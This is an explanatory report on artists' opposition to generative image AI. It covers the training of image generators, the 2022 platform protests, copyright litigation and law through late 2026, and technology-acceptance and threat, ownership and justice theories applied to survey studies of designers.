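# Artists' opposition to generative AI: what explains it, how long it lasts, and what it predicts about public acceptance

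## How artists' work came to be used as training data, and how artists responded

Generative AI is software that produces images, text, music or code after learning patterns from many existing examples, called its training data. Developers trained the image generators released to the public in 2022 largely on pictures that other people had made and put on the web, including many paintings, illustrations and photographs by working professionals. The developers did not ask the makers' permission. Many professional artists oppose these systems, and since late 2022 some have protested, closed their accounts on art websites or gone to court.

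### How an image generator learns from pictures

Training uses pictures paired with captions that describe them. A program adds a random amount of visual noise to a picture, like the static on an old television. It passes the noisy picture and the caption to a neural network (essentially a very long list of adjustable numbers), which estimates the noise. The program compares this estimate with the noise it added, then adjusts the numbers slightly to make the next estimate closer. It repeats these steps over hundreds of millions of pictures. By the end, the network can separate noise from picture for almost any subject, with the caption guiding the process.

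To generate a picture, a user types a description, called a prompt. The program starts with pure noise, and the network removes a little of it at each step, guided by the prompt, until a new picture remains.

The finished network stores numbers rather than picture files, but it can sometimes closely reproduce a training picture, especially one that appeared many times in the data. Courts are still considering whether this means the network "contains" the works.

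Models learn to imitate styles through the same process. Captions on the web often name the artist. If enough pictures are captioned with the same name, the network learns to associate it with what those pictures share, such as a palette, a kind of brushwork or a way of lighting a face. A user who adds the name to a prompt gets a new picture with those traits. Lin (2024), in *Hiding From Generative AI*, an economic study of the art website DeviantArt, gives the example of pictures in the style of Frida Kahlo, and reports that the site's own generator could make three images in 60 seconds for under 10 cents per prompt. Some developers also release their models for anyone to download, and a user can train such a model further on a few dozen works by one living illustrator.

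Copyright generally protects particular works, not styles, so an imitation that copies no single picture may be lawful even if it takes a commission away from the artist imitated. AI companies rely on this distinction. According to PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026), an entry on a case-tracking website, three of them asked a US court in October 2026 to dismiss a suit over about 104,000 car photographs, arguing in part that the generated images copied only a photographic "look".

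Developers took images from the web because no other source had enough of them with text descriptions. Web pages often include a short description of each image for blind readers and search engines, and a program can collect the two together. Asking permission would have meant finding and contacting millions of people. *The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026), a policy brief that Meta paid for, lists the need to license every piece of content among the major barriers to AI development. Developers also argued that exceptions in copyright law already allowed the copying.

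Artists had strong reasons to put their work where such programs could reach it. DeviantArt had more than 75 million registered members by June 2023. Lin describes how artists there sold commissions, character designs and subscriptions, and how games and animation companies searched the site for people to hire. An illustrator who kept work offline to protect it would have lost the main way of finding clients.

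### From the first public generators to a lawsuit

Three image generators opened to large numbers of users within six weeks of each other in 2022. Midjourney began an open test on July 12. OpenAI started inviting a million people from its waiting list to DALL-E 2 on July 20, and Stability AI released Stable Diffusion on August 22.

By Lin's account, most artists on DeviantArt raised no concerns at that stage. They did so on November 11, when DeviantArt launched its own generator, DreamUp, and included every member's artwork in its training data unless the member opted out. Many closed their accounts or stopped posting, and called this theft. After two days, DeviantArt reversed the default so that it would include work only if its maker opted in, but the complaints continued, and Lin later measured a fall in uploads.

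Cheap competition from generators had existed for four months, but the protest came only after artists learned that a site they used had enrolled their own pictures as training data. This timing suggests that the use of their work prompted the protest, but does not prove it. DreamUp also brought AI images into a community of artists, and that alone might have provoked some of them.

A month later the conflict spread to ArtStation, where much of the games industry keeps its portfolios, though the immediate grievance was different. Plunkett (2026), in *ArtStation Has New Owners*, recalls mass protests over the site's failure to act while AI-generated images flooded it. Artists asked ArtStation to ban such images, and in December 2022 it refused.

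On January 13, 2023, the cartoonist Sarah Andersen and other artists sued Stability AI, Midjourney and DeviantArt in federal court in California on behalf of artists in general. *Andersen v. Stability AI* was the first copyright class action against image-generation companies. Runway, another developer of image generators, became a defendant later. In August 2024, Judge William Orrick let the main copyright claims go forward. He noted that two of the artists' theories depend on whether the AI systems contain their works in some form, and left that question for a later stage of the case.

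The later stage of the case has been postponed repeatedly. The court had originally planned a trial for September 2026. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Sarah Andersen's copyright lawsuit, the 1st filed v. AI companies* (2026), a post on a blog about AI litigation, reported in February that the key hearing had moved from November 2026 to February 2027 at the artists' request. In September the judge granted them a further extension, over Stability AI's opposition. The hearing is now scheduled for September 29, 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026). It will cover whether the artists may sue as a class and whether either side can win without a trial. No trial date has been set. Copyright claims remain against all four companies, and Midjourney also faces claims under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark law. Because the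 case has not reached a verdict, a verdict in it cannot explain any change in artists' attitudes since 2023.

Artists continued to act on their opposition through 2026. Epic Games sold ArtStation in August, and the new owners announced in September that they would make protection against AI training the default. Plunkett summarises professional artists' reaction as somewhere between "finally" and "fine, but it's too late", since AI companies had had more than three years to copy the site. In November, *Artists and creators are leaving Etsy in droves* (Foley, 2026) reported departures over the craft marketplace's AI policy. The same month, CNN's *Artists are quitting Instagram and Facebook* (2026) drew on interviews with more than a dozen artists, some of whom had pulled back from Meta's platforms. These reports show that some artists still act on their objections, but not how many do.

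### Where the law stands in late 2026

No major jurisdiction has clearly settled whether AI developers may train on artists' work without permission. In the United States, the question is whether training counts as fair use, a defence that allows some copying without permission, depending on factors such as the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original. Two district court rulings of June 2025, both about books and text generators, differed in their reasoning, according to slides by Contreras (2026), a law professor at the University of Utah. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the judge held that training was fair use but that building a general library from pirated books was not, and the parties then settled. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the judge thought that training on copyrighted works would usually infringe, partly because the product could flood the market with similar works,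 but ruled for Meta because the plaintiffs had not presented the evidence to prove it. A month before these rulings, the US Copyright Office had said that some training may qualify as fair use and some may not, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records*.

The Third Circuit, the first appeal court to rule, ruled against the AI company. On September 29, 2026 it upheld a judgment for Thomson Reuters against Ross Intelligence, a startup that had used the headnotes (short summaries of points of law) in Thomson Reuters' legal database to develop a rival research tool. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the decision as a disservice to fair use. The judges regarded it as an "ordinary copyright case", according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'*. Ross's product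 competed directly with its source, much as artists complain that image generators compete with their work. But it was a search tool and generated no new works, so the ruling applies only partly to image generators.

Cases about pictures are further behind. In April 2026 a California judge allowed most of Getty Images' suit against Stability AI to proceed (Bloomberg Law, *Getty's AI Copyright Suit Survives Stability's Bid for Dismissal*, 2026). Getty, a photograph agency, accuses Stability AI of copying more than 12 million photographs. Disney, Warner Bros. and NBCUniversal are still in court with Midjourney. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026) reports that US courts had not settled the question as of November 5, 2026.

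The United Kingdom has no copyright exception that covers commercial training, and its government has tried and failed to introduce one. In a consultation that opened in December 2024, it favoured letting developers train on any work whose owner had not opted out. More than 10,000 people responded and only 3% backed the plan, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government puts brakes on opt-out copyright exemption for AI*. Respondents chose to take part, and creators had campaigned hard, so the figure is better evidence of mobilisation than of national opinion. Still, by the time the UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) came out on March 18, ministers no longer had a preferred option. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard called the result "essentially a pause and reset". In October the chair of the parliamentary committee for culture complained in a letter, the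 House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026), that it was unclear which minister was responsible.

British courts have not settled whether AI companies may train on copyrighted work without permission. Getty dropped its claim about training during its trial against Stability AI because it lacked evidence that the training took place in Britain. It then lost its main copyright claim in the High Court in 2025 and took the case to the Court of Appeal. Pinsent Masons titled its piece on the appeal *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*.

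A 2019 European Union directive lets anyone copy works they can lawfully access for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, unless the owner has reserved the right. Biga concedes that this opt-out system needs standardised, machine-readable reservations to work. A Hungarian publisher's suit against Google brought the question of whether the exception covers training generative AI before the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court. It is the court's first case on generative AI, according to its press release *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). On November 3, 2026, Advocate General Szpunar, an adviser to the court, recommended that it decline to answer because nothing showed that Google had trained on the publisher's articles. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), he nevertheless treats training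 as a form of copying and appears to place that copying within the exception, though his opinion does not bind the judges.

### What artists object to

This dispute differs from most disputes over automation because generative AI was built from the affected workers' own work and competes with them, often for the same customers. A cash machine does part of a bank teller's job, but it was not built from tellers' past work. Programmers and novelists are in the same position as artists, and some have sued AI companies over their code and books. But visual artists faced the problem early and in public, so their case is useful for testing explanations of the opposition.

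Artists' complaints mix at least three objections. They object to the training because companies copied their work without asking or paying. They object to the outputs because these imitate a recognisable style, pass for human work or crowd it out of view. They also object to losing commissions, clients and jobs. Matty Burnham, a British watercolour artist who spoke to CNN, found AI versions of his paintings on sale through fake profiles in 2024. He would have reason to complain about the outputs and the lost sales even if the generator's developer had paid for every picture it trained on. An artist with plenty of commissions may still resent the copying. The protests of 2022 also mixed these objections, with those at DeviantArt mainly about training and those at ArtStation mainly about outputs.

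How favourably people judge a technology is also distinct from whether they use it. An illustrator may detest image generators but use one because a client insists, while another may have no objection to them but no need for them. About 11% of the artists in Lin's sample posted at least one picture tagged as AI-made. That figure measures use, not what those artists or the other 89% thought of the technology. "Opposition" can similarly mean either an unfavourable attitude or an act such as leaving a website, and people with the same attitude may differ greatly in what they are able to do about it.

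Several established theories of why people accept or resist new technology make different predictions about artists' opposition to generative AI. If artists judge generators mainly by their usefulness, opposition should weaken as the tools improve. If artists object mainly because they fear losing income, opposition should be strongest among those whose clients are leaving. Artists who think the training was wrong may keep objecting even if the tools improve and their income is secure. The question is which explanation correctly predicts how strong the opposition is, who holds it, and whether it fades.

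## Technology acceptance models and their results among designers

Research on why people adopt generative AI often starts from the theory that people use a technology at work when they believe it is useful and easy to use. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of User Attitudes Toward GenAI*, reviewed 243 studies and found that more of them used this type of theory than any other.

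### The Technology Acceptance Model

Fred Davis, an information systems researcher, designed the Technology Acceptance Model to predict whether people would use computer systems in their jobs. In the model, two beliefs shape a person's intention to use a system, and that intention shapes actual use. Perceived usefulness is the belief that the system would improve the person's performance at work, and perceived ease of use is the belief that using it would take little effort.

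Ease can also affect use indirectly, because people may find a tool more useful if it takes less effort. *Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology* (Davis, 1989) found that usefulness correlated more strongly with use than ease did. Its regressions suggested that ease affects use largely by making a system seem more useful.

Three equations express the model:

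Usefulness = a × Ease + error

Intention = b₁ × Usefulness + b₂ × Ease + error

Use = c × Intention + error

Researchers usually convert each variable to a common scale, on which 0 is the average answer and 1 is one standard deviation above it. A standard deviation is roughly the typical distance between one person's answer and the average. The coefficient b₁ is then the expected difference in intention between two people who differ by one standard deviation in perceived usefulness but find the tool equally easy to use. The coefficient b₂ is the same comparison for ease, with usefulness held equal. The coefficient a is the expected difference in usefulness between people one standard deviation apart in ease, and c is the expected difference in use between people one standard deviation apart in intention. The error terms cover everything else, including an artist's anger at how a company trained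 its generator.

The final version of the model also leaves out attitude. *User Acceptance of Computer Technology* (Davis, Bagozzi and Warshaw, 1989) found that attitude carried only part of the effect of perceived usefulness and ease of use on intention. Leaving it out makes the model awkward for studying opposition. An illustrator who plans to use a generator only because a client insists looks the same in the model as an enthusiast.

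By 2003 researchers had at least eight competing models with 32 explanatory variables between them. *User Acceptance of Information Technology* (Venkatesh, Morris and colleagues, 2003) merged these into the Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology, which explains acceptance and use through four factors. Performance expectancy corresponds to usefulness, and effort expectancy to ease of use. Social influence is the belief that people who matter to the user want them to use the system. Facilitating conditions are the equipment and help available. The strength of these effects can vary with the user's age, gender and experience, and with whether use is voluntary.

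Venkatesh and colleagues used data from four organisations, collected at three points over six months. The older models explained between 17% and 53% of the variation in people's intentions, and the unified model explained 69%. It then explained 70% in two new organisations, which is stronger evidence because those data were not used to build it.

### How researchers estimate the coefficients

Researchers cannot observe a belief directly, so they ask several questions about it. *The competence paradox* (Liu, Meng and Zhang, 2026), a survey of Chinese art and design students, measured performance expectancy with three statements. Students rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that image generators were useful for their studies, sped up their assignments and improved their creative productivity. Structural equation modelling treats the three ratings as imperfect measures of one underlying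 belief.

In this method, researchers first check that answers about the same belief rise and fall together and differ enough from answers about other beliefs. Software then estimates all the paths between the beliefs, intention and use at once, by finding the coefficients that most closely reproduce the correlations in the real answers. Researchers judge the remaining mismatch with fit measures such as the comparative fit index, which by convention should reach at least 0.90.

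A model can fit the data well even if it has the direction of causation wrong. An artist may refuse to use a generator because she finds it useless, or she may call it useless because she has already decided to refuse it. In both cases low perceived usefulness goes with low intention to use, so researchers cannot tell them apart from a single survey. If the refusal often comes first, b₁ will overstate how much a better tool would change artists' minds.

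### An invented example

As an invented example, suppose that a = 0.30, b₁ = 0.50, b₂ = 0.10 and c = 0.40 among illustrators. A new version of a generator makes better pictures, and illustrators' average rating of its usefulness rises by one standard deviation while their rating of its ease of use stays the same. Their intention to use it should then rise by 0.50 standard deviations, and their actual use by 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.20 standard deviations.

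If the new version is instead one standard deviation easier to use, intention rises by 0.10 directly. It rises by another 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.15 because an easier tool also seems more useful, for a total of 0.25.

Suppose also that illustrators' average intention is 2.0 on a five-point scale, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The improvement in usefulness would raise the average to 2.4, still on the unwilling side of the midpoint. Two more improvements of the same size would raise it to 3.2, on the willing side. The model therefore predicts that artists become more willing to use generators as the tools improve, at a speed that depends mainly on b₁.

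This prediction also assumes that the improvement makes the tool more useful to the artist who answers the survey. A generator that lets a publisher produce a book cover without hiring anyone is more useful to the publisher, but may not be more useful to the illustrator. The prediction further assumes that differences between people show how one person's answers would change. Researchers usually estimate b₁ by comparing people who rate the same tool differently at one moment, and the effect of an improvement on any one of them could be larger or smaller than that estimate.

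### Whether usefulness predicts designers' intentions

Studies published in 2026 disagree about how much perceived usefulness affects designers' intention to use generative AI. In *Evaluating designers' acceptance of AI generated content using TAM and TRI frameworks*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) concluded that it had no significant effect. The designers they surveyed were 80 third-year product-design students at Fuzhou University in China. In April 2023, the students watched an instructor demonstrate ChatGPT and Midjourney in class, tried the tools, and then filled in a questionnaire.

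The estimated coefficient for usefulness was 0.058, with a standard error of 0.455, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.83 to 0.95. The study could easily have missed a large effect, so it is weak evidence that usefulness has no effect.

Wang and colleagues suggest that everyone now agrees AI is useful, so the belief no longer separates keen students from reluctant ones. That is possible, but the paper has other problems. It gives identical coefficients and standard errors for different paths, which looks like a copying error. Its abstract names insecurity as a key influence on intention through ease of use, but the estimated effect of insecurity on ease of use is −0.059 and not statistically significant. One of the four questions about intention asks whether students would recommend the tools "when traveling with friends and relatives", a phrase that probably comes from a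 tourism survey.

A larger study also found no significant coefficient for usefulness, but its other results explain why. In *The psychological mechanism and heterogeneity of art design students' intention to use AI*, Jiang, Hui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 630 Chinese students. They asked what percentage of the work each student would want AI to do at five stages of a design project, from first ideas to final corrections. The answers averaged 51%.

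Jiang and colleagues put usefulness, ease of use, anxiety about AI, creative confidence and two measures of attitude into one regression. The coefficient for usefulness was only 0.055, while those for attitude to AI in general (0.173) and attitude to using it in design (0.211) were both significant. But students who found AI useful also felt much better about using it (correlation 0.71), so holding attitudes constant hides most of the effect of usefulness. In a separate analysis, each extra point of usefulness on a five-point scale was associated with a share of work for AI about 6.1 percentage points larger, and nearly all of this association was indirect, through the two attitudes.

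This fits the idea that usefulness matters because it makes attitudes more favourable, although the survey cannot rule out the reverse. The effect is also modest. The full regression, which also included the students' gender, year, subject and experience with AI, explained 16.4% of the variation in how much work they wanted AI to do.

Liu and colleagues did find a direct effect. They surveyed 417 students at three Chinese universities in January and February 2026, and fitted an extended version of the unified theory to the responses of the 400 who used image generators. The coefficient was 0.292 for performance expectancy and 0.265 for social influence.

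Chen and colleagues, who combined results from 163 studies of many kinds of users, also found that usefulness predicted intention better than ease of use did. They report the same for the creative industries, though some individual studies of creators found no effect of usefulness. Usefulness probably has a moderate positive association with design students' intentions. The null result from 80 students in Fuzhou is too imprecise to change that conclusion.

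### Ease, skill and actual use

The results on ease of use conflict more sharply. Wang and colleagues estimated a coefficient of 0.870, while Liu and colleagues estimated −0.317, meaning that students who found image generators easier to use were less inclined to use them, other things being equal. Liu and colleagues also estimated a negative coefficient for facilitating conditions, −0.200. They had predicted that both coefficients would be positive.

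Researchers interviewed 20 of the students to find out why. Less experienced students often stopped once a picture was good enough to pass the assignment, and saw no reason to learn more. Students who knew the tools well said the results stayed generic however carefully they worked, so they used generators for early ideas but not for portfolios or final submissions.

These accounts are plausible, but the negative coefficient for ease may be partly a statistical artifact. Ease and self-rated skill with the tools correlated at 0.70, yet their coefficients had opposite signs (−0.317 for ease and 0.526 for skill). On its own, skill had a slightly negative correlation with intention (−0.138). When two predictors overlap this much, small chance variations in a sample can push their coefficients apart. The model's comparative fit index was 0.873, below the usual minimum for acceptable fit.

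Intention was also a weak predictor of use, with a coefficient of 0.202 and a confidence interval that just included zero. The model explained 36% of the variation in intention but only 9.8% of the variation in how often students said they used the tools. Students who rated themselves as more skilled used them less often, as did students who worried more about risks. Leaving out people who never used generators narrows the range of behaviour and may have weakened the link between intention and use. Davis, Bagozzi and Warshaw found a stronger link, with a correlation of 0.63 after 14 weeks, and the coefficient in the review by Chen and colleagues was above 0.5.

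### Adding identity threat to the model

In *Identity Threat as a Barrier to NHS Psychology Professionals' Adoption of Generative AI*, Pye, Hazell and colleagues (2026) surveyed 201 psychologists, therapists and trainees in the UK's National Health Service between March and July 2025. They added a factor closer to what artists complain about, identity threat, which is the sense that a technology devalues what a person is or what their occupation stands for. One set of questions covered threats to professional capabilities, such as control over clinical decisions, and another covered threats to the person's sense of self.

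Usefulness was by far the strongest predictor of intention, with coefficients between 0.67 and 0.69. When Pye and colleagues entered the two threat measures in separate models, threat to capabilities had a coefficient of −0.20 and threat to the self −0.16. When they entered both together, neither coefficient was distinguishable from zero, because the two measures overlap heavily. Adding either one raised the explained variation in intention only from 78.3% to 78.7%.

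That increase may understate the role of threat, because it includes only what usefulness does not already explain. If a therapist who feels threatened by ChatGPT also rates it as less useful, part of the effect of threat will show up as an effect of usefulness. People's answers about usefulness and intention were also very similar, with an overlap of 0.88 on a standard measure where 1 would mean no difference between them.

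Of the 146 people who explained in their own words why they did not use AI in clinical work, 70 gave ethical reasons, mostly about confidentiality, and 36 described a threat to their professional identity. Only 26 mentioned a lack of usefulness, even though usefulness was by far the strongest predictor in the model. Pye and colleagues acknowledge that the Technology Acceptance Model does not easily accommodate barriers such as data protection.

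The table sets the four studies side by side. The coefficients are only roughly comparable, because the models contain different variables.

| Study | People in the analysis | Usefulness → intention | Ease → intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 80 product-design students, China | 0.058 (not significant) | 0.870 |
| Jiang and colleagues | 630 art and design students, China | 0.055 (not significant, with attitudes held constant) | −0.091 (not significant) |
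| Liu and colleagues | 400 art and design students who used image generators, China | 0.292 | −0.317 |
| Pye and colleagues | 201 psychology professionals and trainees, UK | 0.67 to 0.69 | 0.05 to 0.06 (not significant) |

### Why the results transfer poorly to working artists

All three studies of designers surveyed students, who mostly have no regular clients to lose and no long record of published work for a company to copy. The students in Fuzhou answered just after an instructor demonstrated the tools, which may have encouraged favourable answers.

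Liu and colleagues removed the 17 students who never used image generators, which excluded anyone who refused to use them on principle. One of their statements about intention was that the student planned to "continue using" the tools, which applies only to people who already use them. Jiang and colleagues kept the 118 students who had never used AI. Even so, the least willing of the three groups they identified, about a fifth of the sample, would on average let AI do between 20% and 38% of the work at each stage. A survey of people this willing can help explain why some use AI more than others, but it can't explain much about outright opposition because few of them express it.

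None of the four studies followed people over time, so none can show whether reluctance fades as tools improve. They also relied on what people said they did or would do. Recording actual use would be better, and *Empirical Evaluation of the Revised Technology Acceptance Model* (1996) did this for an email system.

This research has not tested the objection to training data that set off the protest at DeviantArt in 2022. Wang and colleagues and Liu and colleagues did not ask students about a company training a generator on their work. Liu and colleagues did ask about copyright, but only whether using a generator for an assignment might lead to a dispute or an infringement. A student could worry about that and not mind the training, or the reverse. Jiang and colleagues measured general attitude to AI by adding the answers to 20 questions into one score, which mixes praise for AI with fears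 of replacement and personal threat. That score cannot show what a student thinks about how developers obtained their data.

### Whether added variables can repair the model

Defenders of acceptance models can reply that these are faults of particular questionnaires. If artists care about identity or consent, researchers can measure those and add them. Jiang and colleagues argue for this kind of extension, saying that usefulness and ease alone miss the tension designers face when a tool both helps them and threatens their identity. The unified theory came from combining older models, and it predicted intentions well in organisations that weren't used to develop it. Pye and colleagues also had some success. They predicted that both kinds of threat would lower intention, and each did when entered into the model separately.

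But an extended model can become so flexible that it fits almost any result. Liu and colleagues predicted the direction of eleven paths. Five clearly matched the predictions, two matched weakly, one was close to zero, and three had the opposite sign. They explained the reversals afterwards, using the interviews. Jiang and colleagues found that anxious students wanted slightly more help from AI, and suggested that moderate anxiety motivates people while high anxiety puts them off. If they had found the opposite, the common view that anxiety discourages use would have explained it. Such explanations become useful once someone tests them on new people.

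Adding attitude as a predictor has a different weakness. Unsurprisingly, students who feel good about using AI want to use it more, but this doesn't explain why artists have an unfavourable attitude towards it.

An extended model could still make a risky prediction about artists if researchers fixed its form in advance. Suppose they add a measure of how strongly an artist objects to the training:

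Intention = b₁ × Usefulness + b₂ × Ease + b₃ × Objection + b₄ × (Usefulness × Objection) + error

Suppose b₁ is again 0.50, and b₃ and b₄ have invented values of −0.60 and zero. An artist whose objection is one standard deviation above average then starts with an intention to use the tool 0.60 lower than that of an average artist who sees the tool the same way. Her intention still rises by 0.50 each time the tool becomes one standard deviation more useful to her, as much as the average artist's would. If b₄ is −0.40 instead, the same improvement raises her intention by only 0.50 − 0.40 = 0.10.

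b₃ therefore affects how reluctant artists are today, while b₄ determines whether better tools will win over those who object most. Jiang and colleagues propose a hypothesis about b₄, that usefulness matters less to students who believe AI reduces their authorship of the final design, but none of the four studies tested it.

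## Theories of threat, ownership and moral conviction

A measure of objection added to an acceptance model could show how much artists' objections reduce their willingness to use generative AI, but not why artists object. Five theories offer explanations. Artists may expect to lose income, feel that AI devalues their identity as artists, feel that developers took something of theirs, resent that nobody asked them, or believe the practice is wrong. One artist can have several of these reasons, but the theories differ on who should oppose AI most and what would change their minds.

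### Economic threat

Economic threat is the expectation of losing income, clients or jobs to a technology. Economists such as Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo describe two opposing effects of automation. A machine that does a task more cheaply reduces demand for the people who used to do it, but the lower costs can also raise demand for other work. For example, a publisher that saves money on covers might bring out more books and need more editors, though this does little to help an illustrator who can't become an editor.

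*Automation, workers' skills and job satisfaction* cites evidence that industrial robots displaced less educated workers more than others. It argues that fear of replacement may hurt low-skilled workers most because they would struggle to find other jobs, but it also sets out the hypothesis that highly skilled workers suffer more. Skill alone therefore gives no clear prediction for artists. How much this fear hurts an artist should depend on how easily clients can switch to a generator and how else the artist could earn a living.

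In psychology, Walter Stephan and Cookie White Stephan developed integrated threat theory to explain prejudice between groups. The theory distinguishes "realistic" threats to a group's resources and safety from "symbolic" threats to its values and identity. *Intergroup Threats* (Stephan and Stephan, 2016) defines a realistic threat as one of tangible harm, such as economic loss, physical harm or theft, so economic threat is only one kind of realistic threat.

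Riek, Mania and Gaertner (2006) combined results from 95 samples and found that, for five types of threat, people who perceived more threat from another group also had more negative attitudes towards it. This association does not show whether the perceived threat or the negative attitude came first. Stephan and Stephan themselves argue that negative attitudes help cause perceptions of threat, so an artist who already dislikes AI may see more danger in it.

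The theory concerns the harm people expect, whether or not it happens. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) found that US workers put their chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years at 20% on average. Yet job postings and layoffs in the more exposed occupations showed no statistically significant response to the spread of generative AI. Illustrators could still have lost work, because many are freelancers and lost commissions don't count as layoffs. The average estimate was the same for workers who used AI in their jobs and those who didn't, which gives no sign that using it reduces the fear.

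Acceptance models predict that artists will oppose generators less as the tools improve, whereas economic threat theory predicts that they will oppose them more, because clients could more easily replace them. If the threat theory is right, an illustrator's opposition should shrink when her commissions hold up or someone compensates her for lost income. Using a generator herself should soften her opposition only if it helps her earn money.

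### Identity threat

Identity threat, which Pye and colleagues measured among therapists, corresponds roughly to the Stephans' symbolic threat. A person can feel it without losing any money. A painter who spent 20 years learning to draw hands may feel the skill means less once anyone can generate a convincing picture of one by typing a sentence.

Research on robots supports the idea that machines can threaten people's sense of being distinctive. In *The Interactive Effects of Robot Anthropomorphism and Robot Ability on Perceived Threat*, Yogeeswaran, Złotowski and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 311 Americans to watch one of four short documentaries. Each featured either an android with hair, skin and clothes or a small robot that was plainly a machine. The robot and narrator described its abilities at weightlifting, tennis, chess and problem-solving, and in half the films they added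 that it could outperform people.

Among viewers who heard that robots could outperform people, those who saw the android rated robots as a greater threat to jobs and safety and to human uniqueness, and were less willing to support robotics research. When the film did not compare robots with people, viewers' threat ratings did not differ significantly between the two robots. Machines seem most threatening when they both resemble people and outperform them. Image generators arguably do both, since their pictures can pass for an artist's and take seconds to make.

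*Can we control it?* (Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck, 2017) compared films of robots that could disregard human commands with films of robots that could only obey. The autonomous robots increased both kinds of threat, as well as opposition to robotics research. Both threats statistically accounted for part of the increase in opposition, and realistic threat often accounted for more. Both experiments raised the two threats together, so neither can show the effect of identity threat alone.

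An experiment about losing one's job did separate them. In *Psychological reactions to human versus robotic job replacement*, Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni (2019) asked people to imagine a firm replacing its staff with either new employees or robots. Reynolds (2019) reports in *People prefer their jobs to be taken by robots, not other workers* that 67% of those who imagined watching from outside preferred that new employees take the jobs, compared with 40% of those who imagined losing their own job.

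Granulo and colleagues explain the reversal by two opposing effects. Being replaced by a robot rather than another person did less damage to people's sense of their own worth, but made them more worried about their economic future. Boston University's research summary, *Do people prefer being replaced by a robot* (2019), adds that the threat to self-worth was consistently the stronger of the two. Technical University of Munich's *Employees less upset at being replaced by robots than by other people* (2019) reports that the project comprised 11 studies with more than 2,000 people, and the effects also appeared among people who had recently lost their jobs.

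This evidence suggests that losing a commission to a machine should hurt artists' self-worth less than losing it to another artist. Fuchs suggested that employee representatives might resist automation less than outsourcing. The artists' protests seem to suggest the opposite. One possible reason is that the effect may depend on people comparing themselves less with machines than with other people, and illustrators can hardly avoid comparing themselves with a generator that imitates their style when a user types their name. The experiments also concerned robots and software in general, and participants had no reason to think that these had learned from their own work.

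If identity threat explains the opposition, opposition should be strongest among people who see being an artist as central to who they are, including amateurs with no sales to lose. It should be weaker when AI pictures are clearly labeled or clients value handmade work. The effect of using generators is less certain. *A meta-analytic test of intergroup contact theory* (2006) found, across 515 studies, that contact between groups typically reduces prejudice, so familiarity with generators might make them less threatening. But generators are not a group of people, and an artist who tries one may feel more threatened after seeing how much of her job it can do.

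### Psychological ownership

Unlike both kinds of threat, psychological ownership depends on where a generator's training data came from. It is the feeling that something is "mine", whether or not one legally owns it. In *Toward a Theory of Psychological Ownership in Organizations* (2001), the management researchers Jon Pierce, Tatiana Kostova and Kurt Dirks argued that people develop this feeling in three ways: controlling a thing, knowing it intimately and investing themselves in it.

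An illustrator usually decides where her pictures appear, knows them well enough to remember the drafts she threw away, and has put months of work and parts of her life into them. When a company trains a generator on them, she loses some control, but she still knows the pictures and has still put herself into them. So she should still feel that they are hers while someone else uses them. She may feel the same about her style.

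Experiments show that possession and effort both raise the value people put on objects. Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler (1990) gave some students a mug and asked for the lowest price they would sell it for. The median was $7.12. Students without a mug, who could choose between a mug and cash, valued it at $3.12. In *The IKEA Effect* (2012), Michael Norton, Daniel Mochon and Dan Ariely had people fold paper cranes and frogs. They offered an average of 23 cents for their own creations, while other people offered 5 cents for the same ones. With Lego sets, the extra value disappeared when builders had to take their work apart.

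These results fit the theory but do not prove it. The price difference for mugs may reflect a general dislike of losses, and people who fold a frog may pay more for it because they enjoyed succeeding. Both studies also involved physical objects that only one person could keep. Artists still have their files after a model is trained on them, so these studies don't show whether people feel a similar loss when someone copies their work.

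A philosophical paper, *AI Art is Theft* (2024), concludes that image generators involve an unethical kind of labour theft. If that is right, artists' feeling of ownership is justified, but the theory of psychological ownership is only that the feeling affects behaviour, whether or not it is justified.

Psychological ownership theory predicts the strongest opposition among artists who know that a company used their own pictures, especially pictures that took years to develop. Removing those pictures, or letting the artists decide how companies use them, should reduce that opposition. Pierce and colleagues expected people to resist imposed changes that take something away from what they own, but to welcome changes they start themselves. An artist who trains a private model on her own drawings might therefore come to like it and still object to Midjourney. Her objection should last as long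 as the company keeps using her work.

### Procedural justice

An artist can also object to how a company made its decision. Procedural justice is how fair people judge that process to be, apart from its outcome. In *The Social Psychology of Procedural Justice* (1988), Allan Lind and Tom Tyler argued that people value a say in decisions because it gives them a chance to influence the result and because it shows that those in charge think they matter. The second reason implies that people may resent being left out even when their opinion would not have changed the result.

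Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tested this in 1990. Students did a scheduling task, and the experimenter set a target for how much they should complete. Some students could give their opinion before the experimenter set the target, others only afterwards, when it could no longer change the target, and a third group had no say. Students who spoke beforehand judged the process fairest, but those who spoke afterwards still judged it fairer than those with no say did.

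A company might therefore reduce some of artists' anger by asking for their views after training. But the evidence comes from a short task with little at stake, so it supports this only weakly, and artists may see a late consultation as a publicity exercise. Fair procedure also seems to matter most when people get a bad result, as Joel Brockner and Batia Wiesenfeld concluded in 1996 from 45 samples. If so, the angriest artists should be those who were not consulted and have also lost work. Artists with plenty of commissions may care less about not being consulted.

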